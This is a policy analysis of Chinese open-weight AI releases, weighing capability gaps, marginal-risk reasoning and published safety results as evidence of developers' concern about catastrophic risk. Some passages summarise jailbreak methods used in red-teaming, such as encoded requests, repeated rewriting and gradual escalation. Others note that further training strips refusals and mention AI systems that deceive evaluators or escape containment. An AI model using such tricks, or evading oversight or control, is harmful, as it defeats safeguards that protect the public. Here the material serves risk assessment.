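# Chinese open-weight AI releases as evidence of developers' attitudes to catastrophic risk

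## The releases and the predictions they are held against

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Since early 2025, several Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), have released near-frontier open-weight models, which are within some months of the strongest publicly available ones. Most came with little or no published safety testing. Some observers take this as proof that the companies do not care about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale. Such harm could come from misuse, in cyberattacks or in biological or chemical weapons, or from loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Others attribute the releases to commercial motives, state policy, or a judgement that the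 models are not yet dangerous enough to withhold.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the numbers for their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the answers. An open-weight developer puts the numbers on a public website. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, distinguishes open-weight release from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Few developers release all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the full data recipe. Someone who downloads a Chinese model can therefore run and alter it without knowing what its developer trained it on.

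A developer that has released a model's weights can remove the file from its own page, but it cannot delete the copies others have made. In 2024, reports emerged that China's People's Liberation Army was using a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta replied that this broke its terms of use, but, as The Diplomat pointed out that December, it had no means of enforcing them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a company hosting its own model can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard that fails, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether, and that it permanently loses all of these options once the weights are out. The same analysis also lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, and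 kinds of safety research that need the weights.

Trained-in safeguards are part of a model's weights, so they are included when the weights are released. For example, a developer can reward a model during training for refusing requests for working malware. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and remove this habit of refusing, often easily, according to AISI. Server-side guardrails are the protections that a company runs around a hosted model, where it can screen requests and answers with classifiers, monitor accounts and ban abusive users. These guardrails depend on control over access, so they are not included with the weights. A company may run strict filters on its own chat app while the downloadable version of the same model has none. In that case, a test of the app is poor evidence about the downloadable version.

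There is also a practical limit on who can run the largest models, which need more than a laptop. In *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk, a podcast about Chinese technology and policy, staff writer Aqib Zakaria said the hardware for one of them costs a couple of million dollars. That price excludes a casual hacker but not a criminal syndicate or, in Zakaria's phrase, "any evil rich guy".

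### From DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis later averaged four benchmarks on a common scale and scored V3 at 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading closed model. DeepSeek R1, which works through problems in steps before answering, followed in January 2025 and made the company famous. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's advances had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of American stocks.

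Developers around the world were already using Alibaba's Qwen models before DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in April 2025. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5. Qwen 3.5 followed in February 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten new open-weight designs from January and February of that year alone, not all of them Chinese.

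The releases that matter most for this report began with DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which the investor Tomasz Tunguz puts at 2.8 trillion parameters, with the weights due later that month. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later it was still the strongest open-weight model from any country.

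### How far behind the closed models they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of the overall gap. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score, and counts the days since. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The count rises by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, or about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

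In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162), so the lag was six to seven months. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then.

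The estimates of three months and of six or seven months differ partly because they cover different subjects. Epoch AI reported in May that its index of general ability gave an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, which is shorter than the lag it found for cyber ability using similar methods. Timing explains some of the rest. Epoch published its cyber estimate less than three weeks before the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights came out, and it measured a model that was already about two months old. Counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the same scores imply a lag of four or five months. The two estimates also rest on different benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

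The British figures are consistent with this. AISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks, counting both from the day of release. In its internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. So the gap had narrowed, but AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

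These numbers all measure the gap to models that companies had already shown to outsiders. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes. The public gap is still more useful for judging a release, because it measures how long other people have had access to comparable ability under a company's supervision. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar tools circulate without the same safeguards.

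### Three predictions

Often, no single release could confirm or refute the claim that Chinese developers "don't care" about catastrophe, or that they will "come round". Such claims are easier to test when sorted by how the developers would behave if each were true.

The bluntest prediction is that Chinese developers would ignore catastrophic risk, however capable their models became. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came close to saying this in Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They compared the danger to Chernobyl, a disaster caused by a flawed design, operators' mistakes and an authoritarian government's handling of the crisis, and argued that Beijing's haste had invited disasters before. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, expressed the view more curtly after the release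 of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that President Biden's order on AI safety had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" Fortune immediately disputed the premise, pointing to measures China had recently adopted. In August 2025, Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, called the same premise cover for a race to the bottom in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*.

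Drexel and Kelley wrote about Beijing, and Sacks about whether Beijing would impose rules, so neither American statement is quite about companies. The claim that engineers at Moonshot or DeepSeek do not mind what their models might do needs separate evidence. Developers may also skip precautions against runaway AI because they think it is a fantasy, rather than because they do not care about the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China's strategy of following closely behind makes sense only if its planners do not really expect superintelligence, though it names DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as a notable exception. Disbelief is a much weaker excuse for ignoring the risk of cyberattacks, because everyone accepts that they happen.

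A more cynical prediction, that of empty pledges, is that developers would sign commitments and talk about safety but do nothing beyond what the law required. The nearest dated statement comes from a July 2026 discussion at ChinaTalk, whose writer Lily Ottinger had visited Chinese laboratories. Ottinger's impression was that researchers there would make their models "exactly as safe as is required by law" and think no further about it. Ottinger said they were short of computing power, and that some of their talk about safety might serve mainly to keep a place in the international research community. Ottinger was describing talk in general rather than any signed document, and said it was unclear how far the researchers believed what they said. The prediction also depends on what the law requires in practice. Zakaria, in the same conversation, doubted that Chinese regulators check models for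 cyber or biological capabilities at all. Their colleague Irene Zhang thought the regulator was probably in close enough contact with the laboratories to know what was coming, whatever the written rules said.

The most favourable prediction, late precaution, is that developers would release models freely while they were fairly harmless, and begin to test, delay or withhold them as they became dangerous. In December 2024 The Diplomat predicted that Beijing would intervene more as the dangers of AI grew. By July 2026 forecasters had a specific threshold in mind, a Chinese equal to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had introduced that model in April, and it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk's staff asked what would happen when a Chinese company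 built its equal. Jordan Schneider, the podcast's host, gave a 65% chance to a restricted release starting with ministries and trusted companies, 20% to an ordinary open release and 15% to the state taking the model for itself. Zakaria, who had read the same speeches and reports, gave the restricted and the open release 45% each.

Most such forecasts concern what the state will do, so they are limited evidence about developers. In ChinaTalk's imagined version of the restricted release, Z.ai postpones its launch, tests the model more thoroughly and takes a plan for limited access to the regulator, but only after a senior official gives a speech. An outsider could not easily tell whether prudence or fear of punishment caused the delay. By August, official policy was moving toward such restrictions. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an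 emerging approach under which basic models would circulate freely, frontier models would face security review and the most sensitive would stay inside China. But forecasts of a clampdown have a poor record so far. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) observed that people had been expecting Beijing to close the ecosystem ever since R1, "Yet the open releases have kept coming."

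That record is weaker evidence against late precaution than it seems, because late precaution and indifference both predict open release with little fuss for models below the danger threshold. The releases of R1 and Kimi K2 fit both. The predictions differ only for models near or past the threshold, which has to be fixed beforehand, or a defender of late precaution can always say that the dangerous model has not arrived yet. If Mythos Preview marks the threshold, Chinese open-weight models were close to it but still below it in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch's cyber index and Mythos Preview at 165, by Mantell and Stewart's figures. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang had said in June that China would have a model of that class before the end of the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be one. Raschka's index puts it level with a closed model from September, five months after Mythos Preview,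 but that index measures general ability, and a model can be strong overall and still lag at hacking.

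## What publishing weights can reveal about a developer's beliefs

Several different beliefs could lead a company to release a model openly with little safety documentation. The company may be indifferent to catastrophic risk. It may care about the risk but judge that current models are too weak to matter. It may worry about the model it is releasing but feel that competition, financial pressure or a shortage of staff leaves it no choice. Or it may think the state should decide what is too dangerous.

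### Four explanations and what they predict

A company would probably behave as follows under each explanation.

| Explanation | Published safety results | Private testing | Paid outside audits | When its model passes the strongest existing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Whatever helps to sell the model | Quality checks and legally required content checks | None, unless a law or a customer demands one | Releases at once, since a record attracts attention |
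| Concern, but models seem too weak | Little, because there seems to be little to report | Enough comparison with other models to support that judgement | Rare at first, more likely as models improve | Tests more, and delays or restricts access if the results are bad |
| Concern, but held back by competition, money or staff | Little, and late | Cheap or partial tests | Few until money or outside help arrives | Releases under pressure, perhaps after a short delay |
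| Deference to the state | What the rules require | What the rules require, with results going to officials | Only if officials want one | Waits for guidance, and releases if none comes |

All four explanations predict thin documentation for an ordinary release, so finding it is only weak evidence for one over the others. Whether a developer tests its models privately and how it handles record-breaking ones are better evidence.

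A company that sincerely thinks its model is too weak to be dangerous must have some grounds for that belief. General benchmarks provide only part of the evidence, so a careful company would at least compare its model with others on cyberattacks and biology. If it has never done so, its confidence is hard to distinguish from indifference. Whether it still releases a model that surpasses the strongest existing one is a slightly unfair test of the belief, though. The company might think that even the best current models are harmless, and release stronger ones in good conscience until they reach some absolute level of danger. As with the prediction of late precaution, it would have to name that level in advance.

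A developer can easily claim that it lacked the means to test a model thoroughly, and outsiders will find the claim hard to check. Lily Ottinger's remark that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power gives it some support, since thorough tests use a lot of computing power. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's assessment of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, allowed for an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The best check is whether a company that raises a large sum then spends some of it on safety staff and audits. A worried company should do so, while an indifferent one has no reason to.

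A company that defers to the state is not necessarily careless, because officials may know more about threats than it does. But Chinese regulators have mostly focused on matters other than catastrophic risk. They require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, according to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes China's 2023 rules on generative AI as concerned chiefly with content control, intellectual property and user rights, and less with testing advanced systems for unexpected behaviour. A deferential company could therefore have obeyed the rules in 2025 without learning whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

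Official interest has since grown. A research paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes more concrete Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk. It also describes the February 2025 launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. If deference is the right explanation, companies should change their behaviour when the rules change, many of them at about the same time.

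### Testing without publishing

A company can test a model without publishing the results. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had evaluated frontier risks but had not made the results public. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed the report and offered a reason for the silence. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, said that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help with fundraising, whereas a Chinese company that advertises its model's dangers may have trouble with regulators and investors. Outsiders don't know what DeepSeek tested or when, so the report is not evidence that the tests were good. If the report is true, however, anyone who counted only published evaluations would have wrongly concluded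 that DeepSeek did no testing.

Developers can also publish safety results long after they release the weights. DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in Nature in September 2025. According to tech360.tv, the paper rated R1 "relatively unsafe" without external risk controls and described how open-weight models could be jailbroken, or tricked into answering requests they should refuse. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but by then people had been downloading the model for eight months.

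American developers' release documents can also understate their safety work. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, released its first open-weight model, Inkling. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these releases closely, noted that day that the model card was much shorter than those American laboratories usually provide. About two weeks later, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* described internal tests for several kinds of harm, early access for four outside testing organisations, and experiments on versions that the company had deliberately trained to stop refusing. Anyone who had read only the model card would have badly underestimated this work.

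Developers may also learn about their models from tests run by others. Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated several DeepSeek and Alibaba models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A published safety policy does not prove that a developer tested its models. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own framework, or whether the framework works.

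### The marginal-risk argument

A developer who cares about catastrophe has one respectable argument for publishing weights with few precautions, which is that the release adds little marginal risk. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects hardly anybody.

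*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could cope, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete. Their own preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. It found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent.

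The result on software flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, which makes that assumption much less secure. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that marginal risk would change as models and defences changed. They did not consider AI takeover, and they said their procedure was not a complete guide to release decisions because it did not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

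The idea still gained support, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that governments and developers should judge openness by its marginal risk.

The difficulty is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In August 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The paper allows that the Chinese companies might also have judged their releases safe, and it calls OpenAI's standard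 "a moving target". The following summer Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling by saying that models of comparable or greater strength could already be downloaded.

Each of these decisions is defensible on its own. Suppose a rule lets developers raise the existing risk by up to 5% with each model release, a figure invented for illustration. Without anyone breaking the rule, ten releases at that limit would raise the total risk by 63%, and twenty would raise it to more than two and a half times the original level.

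A fixed baseline would show the increase in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that has only the technology of, say, 2023 from comparisons with the most dangerous model already available. Developers are often unclear about which they mean. Comparing a model with the latest one available is a reasonable way to judge whether withholding it would help, but it cannot show whether the world has become too dangerous. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's December 2026 policy compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model "at the time", so part of its baseline will also change as stronger models are released.

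At least one Chinese developer has acknowledged the problem in print. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has three contributors from Z.ai. The framework scales precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models: intensive testing and outside audits if it exceeds them, standardised tests if it matches them, and lighter checks if it is well below them. It also warns that small increases across successive releases can compound even when each looks acceptable, and asks developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

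Even a single release that is no more capable than existing models can add risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions that would have to hold for a company to add no risk when it relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weak. Attackers would have to know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The first two conditions are fairly plausible for a famous open-weight model, but a large model may be hard to switch to. If the existing model needs a couple of million dollars' worth of hardware and a new one does the same job on a single machine, the new one gives many more people the ability.

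Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they know of no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Williams and colleagues point out that two models, each with a 1% chance of escaping control, could be twice as dangerous as one. Both claims can be true, because Tse and colleagues compare open models with closed ones, while Williams and colleagues compare two models with one. But a developer who relies on the claim by Tse and colleagues has not shown that its own release adds no such risk.

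Some critics reject the reasoning itself. The essay *marginal risk is bs* argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering everyone's lives, and that normalizing the excuse undermines cooperation to avoid the danger. The arithmetic can also give perverse results. One participant in the discussion under the essay describes three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause disaster. Together they make disaster 99.2% likely. If any one of them stopped, it would still be 96% likely, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points.

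A company indifferent to catastrophic risk can use the marginal-risk argument as easily as a worried one, but the worried company has to find out how its model compares with others. The simplest version of the argument no longer works once a company's model is the best available for download, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. Moonshot could then compare it only with closed models, which their owners still control. That control is imperfect, so the comparison has some value, but it requires evidence about how well the control works.

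### Costly signals

If a company's silence is weak evidence of its beliefs and it loses nothing by making arguments, it makes sense to look at costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to follow through. The most useful ones here are those that a company indifferent to catastrophic risk would have little reason to send.

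CSET distinguishes four ways of incurring the cost. The first is a public commitment, which ties a company's hands. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies made one in December 2024 when they signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a sign of growing consensus. A company loses little by signing unless somebody later notices a breach and penalises it. The second is a sunk cost, such as the fee for an outside audit, which the company cannot recover whatever happens next. Instalment costs fall due later, for example when a company has agreed to continuing verification. Reducible costs come first but may be offset over time. For example, research into how models work internally could improve the product as well as its safety.

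An expensive precaution is not always evidence that a developer worries about catastrophic risk. If a bank requires an audit before buying a company's services, even a developer indifferent to the risk would pay for one. Delaying a record-breaking model is probably better evidence of concern, because the company loses attention and users while its rivals catch up. But a late launch may be due more to a shortage of chips than to caution.

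### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In odds form it is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the company is indifferent ÷ probability of the evidence if it is concerned)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that a company is indifferent rather than concerned start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that an indifferent company would publish no safety results with a release 97% of the time, and a concerned one 85% of the time. If the company publishes no safety results, the odds of indifference rise to 1.14 to 1, because dividing 0.97 by 0.85 gives 1.14. The probability of indifference therefore rises only slightly, from 50% to about 53%.

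Limited evaluation is common among developers of open weights, so 85% may not be too high for a company that cares. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four recommended approaches, and most met none. Publication would have been much stronger evidence than silence. On the same invented figures, an indifferent company publishes 3% of the time and a concerned one 15%, so a company that did publish would have only a 17% chance of being indifferent.

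If the silent company also pays for an outside audit, that is much stronger evidence about its attitude than the silence. Assuming that 5% of indifferent companies and 30% of concerned ones would do this, the odds of indifference fall by a factor of six, from 1.14 to 0.19, and the probability of indifference falls to about 16%.

The result depends heavily on why an indifferent company might pay for an audit. If new legal duties raise its chance of commissioning one from 5% to 20%, while a concerned company's chance stays at 30%, the probability of indifference is about 43%. If the law requires every company to have an audit, the audit is not evidence of attitudes and the probability of indifference returns to 53%. This matters for Concordia AI's evaluation of a DeepSeek model in November 2026, which legal duties may have helped to prompt. The result also depends on the starting estimate.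 A sceptic who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of indifference would still put its probability at 43% after the silence and a purely voluntary audit.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that, among companies with the same attitude, silent ones are as likely as others to pay for an audit. That is doubtful, since a company that is secretive about its own results may not want an outsider to produce more. A careful estimate would use the rate at which silent companies with each attitude pay for audits.

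### Why hundreds of releases are not hundreds of observations

Suppose a survey finds hundreds of releases by nine Chinese companies, nearly all without safety results. The odds should not be multiplied by 1.14 for each release, because a hundred such releases would then turn even odds into about 540,000 to 1 in favour of indifference, which is absurd given how little one of them shows.

A single decision can affect many releases, so they should not be counted as separate evidence of a developer's attitude to risk. A company that has decided not to publish safety results will leave them out every time, whatever its reason. Many releases are also variants of one another. The models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025 included six from Alibaba, three of which were different sizes of Qwen-2.5. If Alibaba had a single policy on documentation, those six releases count as one piece of evidence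 about it. Other models are so small that hardly anyone would expect a test for catastrophic risk, so the lack of published results for them is almost no evidence of the developer's attitude.

Counting companies instead of releases gives at most nine observations. Even if all nine shared one attitude and made their choices independently, the odds would be only about 3.3 to 1. But their choices aren't independent, because the companies answer to the same regulators, compete for many of the same customers and can see that their rivals publish little. Moonshot's silence also doesn't reveal much about what people at Z.ai believe.

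Observing one company repeatedly is more useful when its circumstances change. A developer that stayed silent while it was poor, weakly regulated and well behind the best models faced much the same choice each time. If it then raises a large sum, or its next model is the strongest anyone can download, its behaviour is new evidence.

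## Safety results published with the models

For *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (October 2026), SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found results for 31 models (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. Companies could have tested those models privately, as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes in relaying a Reuters story on the count. The other 13 models presumably had some disclosure that SemiAnalysis could not match to a specific model.

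### What counted as a result

SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model. These could concern harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the same story. A description of a company's testing procedures would not count. This matters particularly for Z.ai. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a graded comparison of AI companies, credits Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk than it had for the previous edition. Such information helps in judging a company, but it doesn't show people deciding whether to download a particular GLM model how that model behaves.

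The rule is lenient about the kind of result, because it counts a toxicity score just as it counts a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that four of the nine launch-day documents described behavioural safety, which is roughly how a model responds to requests it should refuse. Three covered the model's abilities in cyberattacks or biology. So about one release in 286 came with published evidence on the kinds of misuse that could be catastrophic.

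Safety results for sixteen more models appeared after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The timing of the other six results is unclear. Six weeks is a long delay for an open-weight model because the company cannot recall copies people have already made.

SemiAnalysis found safety results for a larger share of releases by start-ups (20 of 317, or 6.3%) than by large companies (11 of 540, or 2.0%). This counts against the theory that developers publish little because they lack money and staff, since Alibaba and Tencent have far more of both than Moonshot does. But part of the difference may come from how large companies release models. If the start-ups are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, they averaged about 63 releases each, compared with 135 for the four large companies. A company that issues many versions of each model and publishes safety results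 only for the main one will have a low rate however careful it is. The start-ups averaged four releases with safety results per company and the large companies just under three, a much smaller gap.

### Whether 857 is the right denominator

SemiAnalysis cautions that its total includes variants of the same model. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, and none of them has built 95 separate near-frontier models. Alibaba released eight Qwen3 models at once in April 2025, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. DeepSeek released R1 together with R1-Zero, an experimental version, and six smaller models trained on R1's answers. If a developer tested only the strongest of eight models, it would have tested the one that mattered most but would have a disclosure rate of 12.5% for that launch.

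The rate is also lower because the period is long. In 2021 few developers anywhere tested language models for catastrophic risk, and DeepSeek did not yet exist. The lack of a biological evaluation for a model from that year is not evidence of how its developer sees such risks now.

A better denominator would be the number of distinct launches, or of models that were near-frontier when released. If, for illustration, the 857 releases came from 100 launches and the nine launch-day results all belonged to different launches, the rate would be 9% instead of 1.1%. That is still low, so the choice of denominator affects how large the problem is more than whether there is one. The figures for reasoning models such as R1, which include many of the most capable releases, support this. Antipov reports that 93% of these models had no published safety results, only slightly below the 94.9% for the whole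 sample.

### What the flagship documents contain

The technical reports for the main releases of 2024 and 2025 give a more detailed picture than the percentages.

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 has no section on the model's safety. It does include a score labelled "safety" from RewardBench, but that benchmark tests how well a model judges other models' answers. A high score means that V3 can often tell which of two answers is safer, not that it would give the safer answer itself. The limitations discussed in the report are practical, such as the amount of hardware needed to run the model efficiently.

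DeepSeek said somewhat more about safety in its January 2025 report on R1. It wrote that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, to make R1 less harmful, and that it had checked the whole response for risks, including the reasoning before the final answer. It also reported that R1 scored below V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge because, after the safety training, R1 refused some of the questions. DeepSeek published no figure for how often R1 gave harmful answers.

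Alibaba's Qwen3 report groups some benchmarks under "alignment", a word safety researchers use for making a model's goals and behaviour match what people want. These benchmarks measure how well the model follows instructions, writes and pleases human judges. None of them tests for harmful answers. Alibaba did release Qwen3Guard in September 2025, a family of open-weight classifiers that anyone running a model can use to screen requests and answers. Qwen3Guard contributes to safety, and is probably more useful than another toxicity score would have been, but it doesn't show what the largest Qwen3 model can do without the filter.

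Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025 and a technical report later that month. The report includes a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an automated tool, to generate hostile prompts about harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security, and tested them on Kimi K2 and several DeepSeek and Qwen models. Some prompts were plain requests. Others used tricks such as encoding the request, rewriting it repeatedly until something worked, or escalating gradually over a conversation. Gradual escalation generally lowered the models' pass rates. The exercise was small, with only a few prompts for each combination of topic and trick, but Moonshot published specific results for Kimi K2 and its rivals.

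Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5, published in August 2025, shortly after the weights, gives results on SafetyBench. This benchmark asks multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health, privacy and bias. GLM-4.5 scored about the same as Kimi K2. Multiple-choice tests are easy to run and their results are easy to compare across models, but a model can choose the safe answer on the test and still write the unsafe one when a user asks for it.

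| Flagship model | Weights released | Developer's safety results at launch | Developer's later safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | None | Not in its own technical report |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | None, though the report describes safety training | Benchmarks and jailbreak tests in Nature, September 2025 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | None | Not in its own technical report |
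| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | None | Automated red-teaming, later in July |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | None | Multiple-choice safety benchmark, August 2025 |

Under SemiAnalysis's rule, none of these five flagships had a safety result at launch, but at least three had one within eight months. Five models are a small sample and do not represent all nine companies. Still, three in five is far above 3.6%, so the developers published more about their most important models than one would infer from the overall count.

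According to ПРАЙМ, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such results. The 2026 flagships DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K3 and the GLM-5 series up to GLM-5.3 all came out before the September cut-off, so by this finding none had a full set of published tests, though some may have had partial ones. Antipov reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages, came closer than the others to an evaluation of this kind.

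That would be a considerable change for Z.ai, from multiple-choice questions in August 2025 to something like a dangerous-capability evaluation a year later. It fits the prediction of late precaution, since GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. But it is one model from one company, and other developers had not followed by mid-September. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, too late to be counted.

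### Refusals and capabilities

Most of the published results measure refusals, which matter less for open weights than what the model is able to do. Further training can remove refusals, so a pass rate on hostile prompts applies only to the model as its developer released it. Removing them does little harm if the model can't plan an attack on a computer network, but if it can, the high refusal rate reported at launch offers only brief protection.

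A developer worried about catastrophe would want to know what its model could do with the refusals removed. Refusal tests still have some value, since many users never modify a model and some would-be criminals lack the skill to do so. They also suit the rules Chinese companies work under, which, according to ПРАЙМ, do not require developers to carry out or publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. A national framework from September 2026 covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from isolated test environments, but Antipov notes that it sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models.

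### DeepSeek's safety evaluation in Nature

DeepSeek published its most detailed safety results of 2025 in the supplement to its Nature paper, eight months after it released R1's weights. Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models* describes these results as DeepSeek's first published safety evaluation of its models.

DeepSeek tested R1 on public benchmarks for harmful answers, bias and excessive refusal, and compared it with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. It also wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics. Further tests covered jailbreaks and dozens of languages. DeepSeek ran its own models with and without the risk-control system it uses in its hosted service. That system looks for suspicious keywords and then has a language model review the conversation.

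This design makes the results unusually relevant to open weights. The risk-control system is a guardrail that runs on the server, so the figures that include it describe DeepSeek's own service, and only the figures without it describe the model people download.

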